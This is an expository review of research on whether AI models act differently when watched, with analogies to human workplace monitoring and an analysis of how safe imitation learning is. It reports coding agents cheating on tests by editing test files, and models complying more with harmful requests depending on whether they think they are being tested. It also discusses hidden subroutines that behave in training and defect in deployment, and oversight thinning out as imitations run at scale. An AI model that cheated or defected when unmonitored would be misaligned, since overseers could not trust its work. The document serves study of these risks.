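A model can mention a hint without admitting that it used it. In the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer in only about 22% of trials, and a model that ignored the hint had little to disclose. Mehta also identified mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "verified", which may have missed some and miscounted others. A smaller test measured conduct more directly by recording how often models followed the hint. They did so in 29.5% of trials with ordinary instructions and 35.0% with the monitoring notice, so there was no sign that monitoring made them less likely to follow it.

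### Cheating on coding tasks

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of conduct. Ozer and Nti gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the faulty test. In half of the runs, they told the agent in a note that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards.

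| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 60 runs. Ozer and Nti preregistered a single test that combined the first five models, and it did not find a significant effect. They added Kimi and Gemini later, and they describe the comparisons for individual models as exploratory. Even so, Kimi's cheating fell from 57 runs to 26, a change far too large to attribute to luck. Because some models respond strongly to a note about an auditor and others do not respond at all, an average over models is not very informative.

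It is less clear that the note worked by making agents expect to be caught. The instructions conflicted by telling the agent to follow the specification but also saying that the task would be accepted when every test passed. When Ozer and Nti later added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. The auditor note may have had a similar but weaker effect by suggesting that someone cared how the agent passed the tests.

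The agents' reports help distinguish misunderstanding from concealment. Agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the runs where they cheated. Kimi then explained it clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked for the test to be corrected, which a shirking employee would be unlikely to do. GPT-5.6 explained it clearly in 19 of 103 cheating runs, and Gemini in none of 120.

Ozer and Nti also gave the models written dilemmas and examined their reasons for refusing a shortcut. When asked to assume human impulses, GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons in 88 of 100 refusals and never cited fear of being caught. DeepSeek mainly cited that fear, or damage to its standing, in 17 refusals, and Qwen did so in 36. By these answers, GPT-5.6 fits the conscience account of the fundraisers, and the other two sometimes fit the rational-cheater account. But on the coding tasks, GPT-5.6 cheated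 less when it was told to expect an auditor, while DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed, so a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether its restraint depends on monitoring.

### A suspected test is different from an auditor

Telling a model about an observer can also suggest that the situation is artificial. To study this suspicion in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) collected passages in which a model's reasoning raised the possibility of a test and passages in which it only worked on the task. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished the two with 93–95% accuracy. By strengthening or weakening that pattern, they could make the model reason about tests more or less often without changing the request.

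They applied this to 150 harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript, and counted how often three open models carried them out. The percentages below are for requests that named real institutions.

| Model | Sense of being tested lowered | Unmodified | Sense of being tested raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

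Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful requests when its awareness of being tested was lower, as expected if that awareness had made it more cautious. The other two models carried out fewer. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a test can make a model treat the consequences as unreal. All three unmodified models were also more likely to forge documents for an invented university than for a real one, which fits this explanation.

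Patients on a hospital ward can still be harmed while an auditor is watching. But telling a language model that it is being evaluated may imply both that misconduct will be noticed and that it will harm nobody, which should push the model's conduct in opposite directions. Abdelnabi and Salem also acknowledge that ideas about tests are entangled inside the models, so their method may have altered more than one of them.

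### Being told nobody is watching, and being told nothing

A prompt that doesn't mention observers may not work as the unmonitored condition, because it is not the same as a promise of privacy. Mao (2026) explains the difference in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*. A person who is told that nobody is watching may wonder whether it is true or why anyone bothered to say it, and could become more candid or more guarded depending on how much they trust the claim. Mao's experiment tested how three small models explained rare software failures, and its prompts did not say whether the models were being observed.

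Mao goes further and argues that the models in that experiment had no concept of an observer to believe in or doubt. That is harder to accept, because even when a prompt leaves observers out, the model has learned from text full of them. A model told nothing about being watched may still guess, and act on the guess. The prompts that Abdelnabi and Salem used did not announce a test either, yet the possibility of one appeared in the unmodified models' reasoning in 7–23% of cases, depending on the model and the set of requests.

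The fundraisers at Site D also had to guess whether anyone would check their pledges. If a manager had told them that nobody would, some might have suspected a trap. An agent that processes expense claims at night usually won't be told whether it is watched either, so how it behaves without that information may matter more than how it behaves when promised privacy.

A complete experiment would have three conditions, and none of the main studies of models acting as themselves has all of them:

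| Study | Told it is watched | Told it is unwatched | Told nothing | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covas and Hidalgo Toledo | Yes | Yes | No | Style of debate |
| Mehta | Yes | No | Yes | Mentions of a hint |
| Ozer and Nti | Yes | No | Yes | Cheating on code |

Without the middle condition, the coding experiment can show that an auditor note reduced Kimi's cheating, but not whether a promise of privacy would have increased it.

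### Models playing people

Experiments in which the model plays a person are more relevant to this report's question, because their results can be compared with what people do. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play named characters in a *public goods game*. Each of four players receives $20 and decides how much to put in a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and is then split equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping the money.

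In five games, simulated players announced their contributions where the others could hear. In another five, each player went to a separate room and told only a moderator. They contributed about 60% of their money in the open games and 35% in the private ones. In a review of 71 laboratory studies, people contributed only 6% more when contributions were visible. The simulated effect was therefore in the right direction but about four times too large.

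Ten games is a small sample, and players in the open games could also copy one another, which may explain some of the difference. The private games were also observed, since the moderator heard every amount. Most importantly, keeping your own money in this game is selfish but breaks no rule, so the experiment tested generosity in front of peers and did not test honesty in front of an inspector.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that models share more money in two standard bargaining games when told that a third party is observing. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of simulated survey respondents, describes earlier findings that models give more socially acceptable answers when the prompt suggests that someone is judging them. People do the same. *Law in Silico* (2025) varied the severity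 of punishment and found that simulated people committed fewer crimes when they expected it to be harsher. But research on human offenders suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than severity.

Studying promises comes closer to testing honesty. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added to the public goods game a manager who could see what each player gave and punish those who gave too little. The six models played as AI agents, not as people. When punishment became anonymous, most of them broke more of their public promises to contribute, with GPT-4o's rate rising from zero to 2.4%. But the manager could still see every contribution, so the change affected what players knew about the punishment, not their chance of being caught.

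The same study reports that Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds on its own and in every round under a manager. Monitoring by the manager may explain very little of this increase, because the managed groups could also talk to one another, and communication without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95% in a separate experiment.

No published simulation appears to repeat what happened at the call centre, where checks stopped and later returned. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, note that earlier simulated societies did not examine what happens when enforcement is withdrawn partway through. Their simulation places traffic officers near some junctions, but its prompts tell agents to consider detection less likely the further away an officer is, and to see almost no risk when no officer is present. The agents' caution near officers therefore comes partly from the prompts, so it cannot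 show what a model learned from human text.

A simulation that got the average gap right might still not reproduce a particular demonstrator's gap. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave models each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked them to predict that person's other answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between person and model averaged only 0.20. In earlier work cited by Sreedhar and colleagues, a model's predictions of experimental results correlated at 0.85 or more with the real results. Models seem to predict how people in general respond to an experiment much better than they predict how one employee differs from another.

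### Why post-training could explain the differences

None of these results isolates the effect of imitation, because the models tested had already been through post-training, in which developers reward some answers over others. A difference between the watched and unwatched conditions could come from the human text, from post-training, or from both.

Post-training could create a gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct that training on human text did not. Developers often reward answers that human raters prefer, so a prompt about human evaluation may resemble the situations in which careful answers earned a reward. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo offer a similar explanation for their results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compared people and models on survey questions about short fictional cases, found that socially desirable answering was particularly strong in models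 trained to follow instructions.

Post-training could also remove a gap that imitation had produced. The two Claude models never cheated on the coding tasks, with or without an auditor. The experiment doesn't show whether their training text would have led them to cheat when unobserved and post-training prevented it, or whether they would never have cheated on these tasks even without post-training.

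A language model's training can still affect its answers when it plays a person. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes a simulation that predicted most participants would answer all ten questions correctly, and suggests that training for honesty and helpfulness contributed to this unrealistic accuracy. A simulated employee might be unrealistically honest for the same reason.

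In Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, seven models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers as themselves and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation. Nearly all of the 64 came from DeepSeek and Qwen. The instruction to assume human impulses may have brought out behaviour learned from human text, but it may also have signalled that the researchers wanted to see some weakness.

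### The same task before and after post-training

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the same task to a model before and after post-training. Several developers of open models publish both versions. The earlier version, called a *base model*, continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so the task would have to be a document that both versions could continue. It might be a log of the calls in a fundraiser's shift and their outcomes, which stops just before the fundraiser enters the next pledge.

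One copy of the log would include a memo saying that supervisors were phoning donors back, a second would include a memo saying the call-backs had ended, and a third would have no memo. The researchers would then count the false pledges in the language model's continuations of each version.

| Gap before post-training | Gap after post-training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, about the same | The model learned it from human text |
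| No | Yes | Post-training created it |
| Yes | No | Post-training removed or hid it |
| No | No | Neither produced a gap on this task |

The comparison needs many more runs than the coding experiment had. Suppose the base model entered false pledges 10% of the time when watched and 25% when unwatched, and the post-trained model did so 2% and 12% of the time. Post-training would have reduced the gap from 15 points to 10. Detecting that reduction reliably would take roughly 1,300 runs in each of the four conditions, whereas Ozer and Nti ran 60 per model with and without the auditor note.

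Each run should also begin a new conversation. When Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between money now and more money later, a sentence about pressure had a 4.5 times larger effect in a follow-up question than in a fresh conversation. They think the models treated a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A model shown both memos in one conversation might behave differently after the second for the same reason.

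Even if the base model showed a gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct, the gap might not come from descriptions of people. Recent training text also includes conversations with AI systems and articles about their behaviour in tests, so the base model could be imitating AI systems. Researchers could check this with a model trained only on text written before chatbots became common. They would also need to give the task to real people, since a simulated fundraiser who cheats more when the call-backs end could still cheat far more or far less than the real fundraisers did.

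## The argument that a faithful imitation is safe

If an imitation behaves like a person, it should do no worse than a person would. Cohen and Hutter apply this idea to human extinction in *AI Magazine* (November 2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept everyone's death. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of anyone. Training pushes an imitation to become indistinguishable from people, so they conclude that even a very advanced one would probably not do this.

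The conclusion applies only to extinction, not to lesser harms. People invent pledges, skip receipts and hire their relatives, so a very faithful imitation could do the same.

### Hidden goals and missing opportunities

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitation is unsafe, most of which assume that some part of the imitation acquires goals of its own. One, from Krueger, is that perfect planning may be simpler to describe than human planning, so a learner might settle on it instead. Cohen and Hutter reply that the two are easy to tell apart, because people plan a little lazily and nobody in the recordings takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task. When Cohen made a similar point in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called it a very good argument, but also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan before it learned the limits on how people plan,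 and could be dangerous in the meantime.

Another of the six describes something closer to the gap between monitored and unmonitored conduct. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A subroutine with its own goal might predict people accurately throughout training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue that goal in deployment. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after its prediction, because nothing it did in training visibly affected that world. They add that its only useful contribution during training would be to approve the prediction of human behaviour. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the subroutine. They are less sure of this second point, because it depends on how the network is built.

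Neither answer applies to a gap that the imitation learned from people. If the recordings contain a monitoring cue, the part of the network that responds to the cue makes the network's predictions more accurate, so training will preserve that part.

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection, to the premise about history, in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper. Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe but found the reasoning weak. In Barnett's view, nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of who would if they could. Vasco Grilo replied that few people want the means to do it, since a person who already has millions gains little from trillions. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' broad consent, supposing they could get and keep it.

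History has the same weakness as the recordings from checked weeks at the call centre. Everyone in it was constrained by rivals, laws and limited means, so it cannot show how people would behave without those constraints. The premise about extinction is stronger, because most people want humanity to survive for reasons, such as their families, that have nothing to do with who is watching. Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some extremists want most or all of humanity dead, and that someone could build an imitation of them. Grilo thought such groups would not train the most powerful models.

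### A learner that asks when it is unsure

All this assumes that the imitation is a good one. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe a learner that starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and is still relatively safe while it learns. It works as follows:

1. The learner begins with a list of models, each a complete account of how the demonstrator might act, and gives each model a weight.
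2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the learner raises the weights of the models that predicted it well.
3. It keeps the models that are still plausible, which means those whose weight is not negligible compared with the better ones. A setting called α fixes the cut-off.
4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
5. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

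Suppose three plausible models of a fundraiser put the chance of a false pledge at 1%, 2% and 5%. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability any of the models gives it, so it enters a false pledge 1% of the time and a genuine one 95% of the time. It asks the fundraiser in the remaining 4% of cases, and would never ask if the models agreed exactly.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of asking shrinks towards zero, although the learner may never stop asking altogether. They also proved that the true model of the demonstrator very probably stays among the plausible ones, provided that it was on the list to begin with and α is small enough. As long as it does stay, a simple limit applies at every step:

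chance that the action occurs ≤ (1 + *q*) × chance that the demonstrator would take it

Here *q* is the chance that the learner asks the demonstrator. The limit holds because the learner gives each action its lowest plausible probability, which cannot exceed the true one, and the demonstrator's own choices add at most *q* times the true probability. If the fundraiser's real rate of false pledges is 2% and the learner asks 10% of the time, the combined rate cannot exceed 2.2%. An action the demonstrator would never take has no chance of occurring.

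The limits for successive steps multiply, so small excesses can accumulate over a long period. The main theorem addresses this by showing that if a bad event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the learner acting. The event can still be far more likely with the learner than with the demonstrator.

In one of the paper's examples, a learner recommends restaurants on behalf of a travel agent with three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner starts with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the learner handled about 96% of the requests by itself.

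That is an impressive result, but the theorem guarantees much less. If every model starts with the same weight, the example's numbers make the bound useful only for events that the agent would cause with a probability below 1 in 10^(10^19). In practice, the theorem protects against things the demonstrator would never do. The limit on single steps is much more informative about everyday misconduct such as false pledges.

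### Whose conduct the guarantee covers

The learner adjusts its models only when the demonstrator chooses an action at its request. The guarantee therefore covers how the demonstrator acts when asked, not how the same person acts when working alone. A fundraiser asked by the system will usually know that someone may read the answer, so these answers are monitored conduct.

Asking the demonstrator can work in the company's favour when the banner shown in checked weeks disappears. An ordinary clone trained only on those weeks will then enter false pledges at whatever rate its design produces. A learner that can ask still has plausible models in which employees never cheat in unchecked weeks and others in which they always do. The lowest probability across these models is zero for a false pledge and zero for a genuine one, so the learner asks every time. If the fundraisers it asks enter false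 pledges 2% of the time, it will settle near 2% without the banner too. It also does not treat its own false pledges as evidence that the demonstrator is dishonest, because only the demonstrator's choices change the weights on its models.

The theorem holds whatever the demonstrator's motives are. A fundraiser may be honest from conscience or from fear of detection, and in either case the learner ends up close to how the fundraiser behaves when asked to demonstrate. The theorem therefore offers no protection against bad conduct that continues during those requests. If the company disguised its requests as ordinary calls in an unchecked week, the learner would settle near 5%.

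Something similar could happen gradually without any disguise. The Tanzanian clinicians soon relaxed in front of their observer, and a demonstrator who has answered hundreds of requests may also stop feeling observed. The learner would then imitate this more relaxed conduct, and doing so would be correct by the theorem's standard.

Other parts of the guarantee, including the theorem about bad events, depend on a condition that Cohen and colleagues call *fairness*. An action must have the same consequences whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator must not behave differently because the learner made some of the earlier choices. The limit on single steps holds without this condition.

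Even if software imitates employees faithfully, a company could easily get different results from it by checking its work less. If the company phones donors to confirm the pledges that employees record but not those that the software records, an employee's false pledge may be discovered within hours while an identical one from the software stays in the accounts. Employees might also take less care over a case that the software had already handled for an hour, either because they assume it was right or because they can blame it if it was wrong.

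The learner's list of models must also include one that matches the true demonstrator, a condition that Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. Monitoring makes this harder because the models predict actions from the recorded history, which may omit what the demonstrator knows about the monitoring. For example, a fundraiser may hear in the canteen that the call-backs have stopped and change their conduct. Nothing in the history would explain the change, and possibly no model on the list would predict it.

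Cohen and Hutter could reply that it hardly matters whether an imitation follows a person's watched or unwatched conduct, because unwatched conduct is human too and seldom catastrophic. The workplace studies support this reply. Hospital staff who neglect to clean their hands can seriously harm patients, but nothing in these studies resembles an attempt to take control of anything beyond the job. The reply is persuasive about the risk of extinction as long as the imitation stays in situations like the ones people already face.

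### Situations far from the recordings

Critics doubted from the start that a faithful imitation would be safe. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, shared another commenter's worry that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either. Cohen's plan involved imitations that manage other imitations, and Dai asked whether the managers might come to want power over the whole world so that they could remake it to suit their own values. They might also work out that they were not human, which no manager in the recordings had to cope with.

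Cohen suggested asking what the real people would do if the system called them in to choose the action. If well-adjusted people would not panic or try to seize power at that point, the imitation should not either. The asking learner actually calls them in, handing them the decision whenever its models make conflicting predictions about a strange situation.

The people who answer are not in the strange situation, though. They have homes and colleagues, and they know that someone will see their answer, which should make them more sensible than a person who had been running an organisation of copies for years. That makes the learner safer, although it also makes the imitation less faithful. The safety benefit depends on people understanding what they are deciding. Dai pointed out that real people cannot see everything a much faster imitation has seen. Cohen thought they could do well enough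 on most tasks by reviewing perhaps the last 100 actions, but a harmful plan that took 10,000 actions might look ordinary in the last 100.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) offer another way to decide when a situation is unfamiliar. They study an agent that cannot undo its worst mistakes. For example, it may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, it can learn which is which only by trying one and risking permanent low reward. Their agent asks a mentor when nothing it has experienced is similar enough to the present situation, and otherwise relies on the similar cases. They proved that its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink to zero over time.

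The shortfall may shrink very slowly. Cutting the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall to a tenth takes about a million times as many steps if two numbers are enough to describe how situations differ, and about 10^22 times as many if ten are needed.

Plaut and colleagues also compare their agent with a mentor who knows about the request. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity their agent uses. An expense claim at midnight looks much like the same claim at noon. If the measure leaves out whether anyone is around to check, the agent will not ask for help when the office is empty. It will rely on what the mentor did at noon, which is what the employer wants if the mentor was careful then.

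### The same 16 checks at a hundred times the speed

An imitation can also end up in conditions unlike those it was trained on just by working faster. Suppose a fundraiser secures 160 pledges a week and the company phones back 16 of the donors. An imitation working a hundred times faster secures 16,000 pledges a week, but the company still has time for only 16 calls.

| | Fundraiser | Imitation |
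|---|---|---|
| Pledges a week | 160 | 16,000 |
| Call-backs a week | 16 | 16 |
| Share of pledges checked | 10% | 0.1% |
| False pledges a week at a rate of 2% | 3.2 | 320 |
| False pledges the call-backs find, on average | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The 16 call-backs measure the imitation's rate of false pledges as precisely as they measured the fundraiser's, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. But the company loses the ability to catch individual false pledges. It used to miss about three a week and now misses nearly 320, although the imitation is no less honest than the person it copies.

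Asking the demonstrator does not scale well either. If the imitation asked about only 1% of its pledges, it would ask 160 questions a week, which is as many pledges as the fundraiser used to handle in total. A company under pressure to save money would want fewer questions or faster answers.

An imitation of a person restrained mainly by scrutiny might become more ambitious as checks became rarer, because its own history may indicate that they have. If 2% of a person's pledges are false and 10% of pledges are checked, the chance of making 1,600 pledges without one failing a call-back is only 4%. If only 0.1% are checked, the chance is 97%. If people in the recordings cheated more after a long run without deductions, the imitation would have learned to do so too. Similarly, an imitation of a manager whose recordings include a period of weak oversight might start to request a larger budget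 or more copies of itself.

A faithful imitation might not become bolder when checks are rare. It has no bonus to gain or job to lose, and it copies what people did without necessarily copying their reasons. If the recordings contain only closely watched work and no reports of failed checks, they may not link rare checks to bolder behaviour at all. The people recorded may not have been hiding any ambition either, since some people are restrained by conscience, and managers who escape scrutiny may prefer a quiet life to building an empire.

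The second answer seems more likely for a narrow clone trained on well-supervised work. The first is a more serious possibility for a system built on a language model, because the model's training text describes many people who changed once they had power and nobody could stop them. No experiment has tested either case at such speeds.

Scale matters even if the imitation's character never changes. Suppose a demonstrator has a 1% chance of doing something disastrous in a year of work. An imitation that works a hundred times faster does a century of such work in a year, which raises the chance to about 63%. The theorem about bad events compares the imitation with a demonstrator who takes the same number of actions, so it does not rule out this increase.

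In the 2019 discussion, Cohen was optimistic about keeping many fast imitations under control. He argued that their operators could watch everything they did and reward or punish them with almost no effort, conditions he called "a dictator's dream". Software could make the call-backs too, which would bring the audit rate back up to 10% or higher. Dai doubted that such control would be robust and worried about how it would affect the values of the people who held it. The operators would have far more power than any manager in the workplace studies, and it is not obvious who would check on them.

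### Adding rewards to an imitation

Imitation alone produces roughly human performance, so developers who want better performance often continue training with rewards. To stop the system from pursuing the reward in bizarre ways, they can penalise it for moving too far from the original imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can fail even when the imitation is excellent.

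The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which is roughly how much evidence the new system's behaviour would provide that it is not the original imitation. Making an outcome certain when the imitation gives it probability *p* requires a divergence of ln(1/*p*), measured in units called nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the system to always follow a course of action that the imitation would have followed once in 22,000 times.

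A careful imitation must allow for the possibility that the demonstrator would behave oddly in a new situation, because its training data doesn't show what the demonstrator would do there. This is especially true of odd behaviour that is simple to describe. The imitation by itself would rarely act this way, but a system that seeks reward can look for the odd behaviour that brings the most reward and adopt it permanently.

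Cohen and colleagues proved that, for an idealised imitation, the penalty for switching to behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward in a new situation can be low. The penalty depends mainly on how simply the reward and the new situation can be described. More recordings of the demonstrator help only by leaving fewer simple situations that are still new, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. The result holds even if the demonstrator never behaved this way.

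They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher that was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for more replies. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The first few silences used much of that limit, but once silence had become the pattern, continuing it used almost none.

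Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original imitation above this teacher 89% of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably, but the original was still rated higher 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The behaviour was harmless, and the models were too weak to test the full theory, but the result shows how easily a reward can turn an imitation away from the people it learned from.

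The fundraising clone is vulnerable in a more ordinary way. In the example with two kinds of employee, the clone behaved like a frequent cheater in 40% of unchecked weeks. Suppose the company rewards it for each pledge, and false pledges are quicker to enter than real ones. Making the clone behave like a frequent cheater every week would use at most ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9 nats, of a 10-nat budget, however many pledges it then enters. The rate of false pledges in unchecked weeks would rise from 5% to 9.5%. Rewards could similarly select for the behaviour of a much rarer and more dangerous kind of person, of the sort Miller had in mind, if the training data included any.

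Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the rewarded system close to the asking learner instead. That learner very probably never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so a system that stays within a given distance of the learner also stays within that distance of the demonstrator. The system still cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do. However, it must sometimes stop and ask, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

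This would not remove the demonstrator's ordinary lapses either. If the demonstrator enters false pledges 2% of the time when asked, a budget of 10 nats would let the rewarded system enter them 3% of the time for about 4,500 pledges. The fundraiser would take more than six months to enter that many, and the imitation would take about two days.
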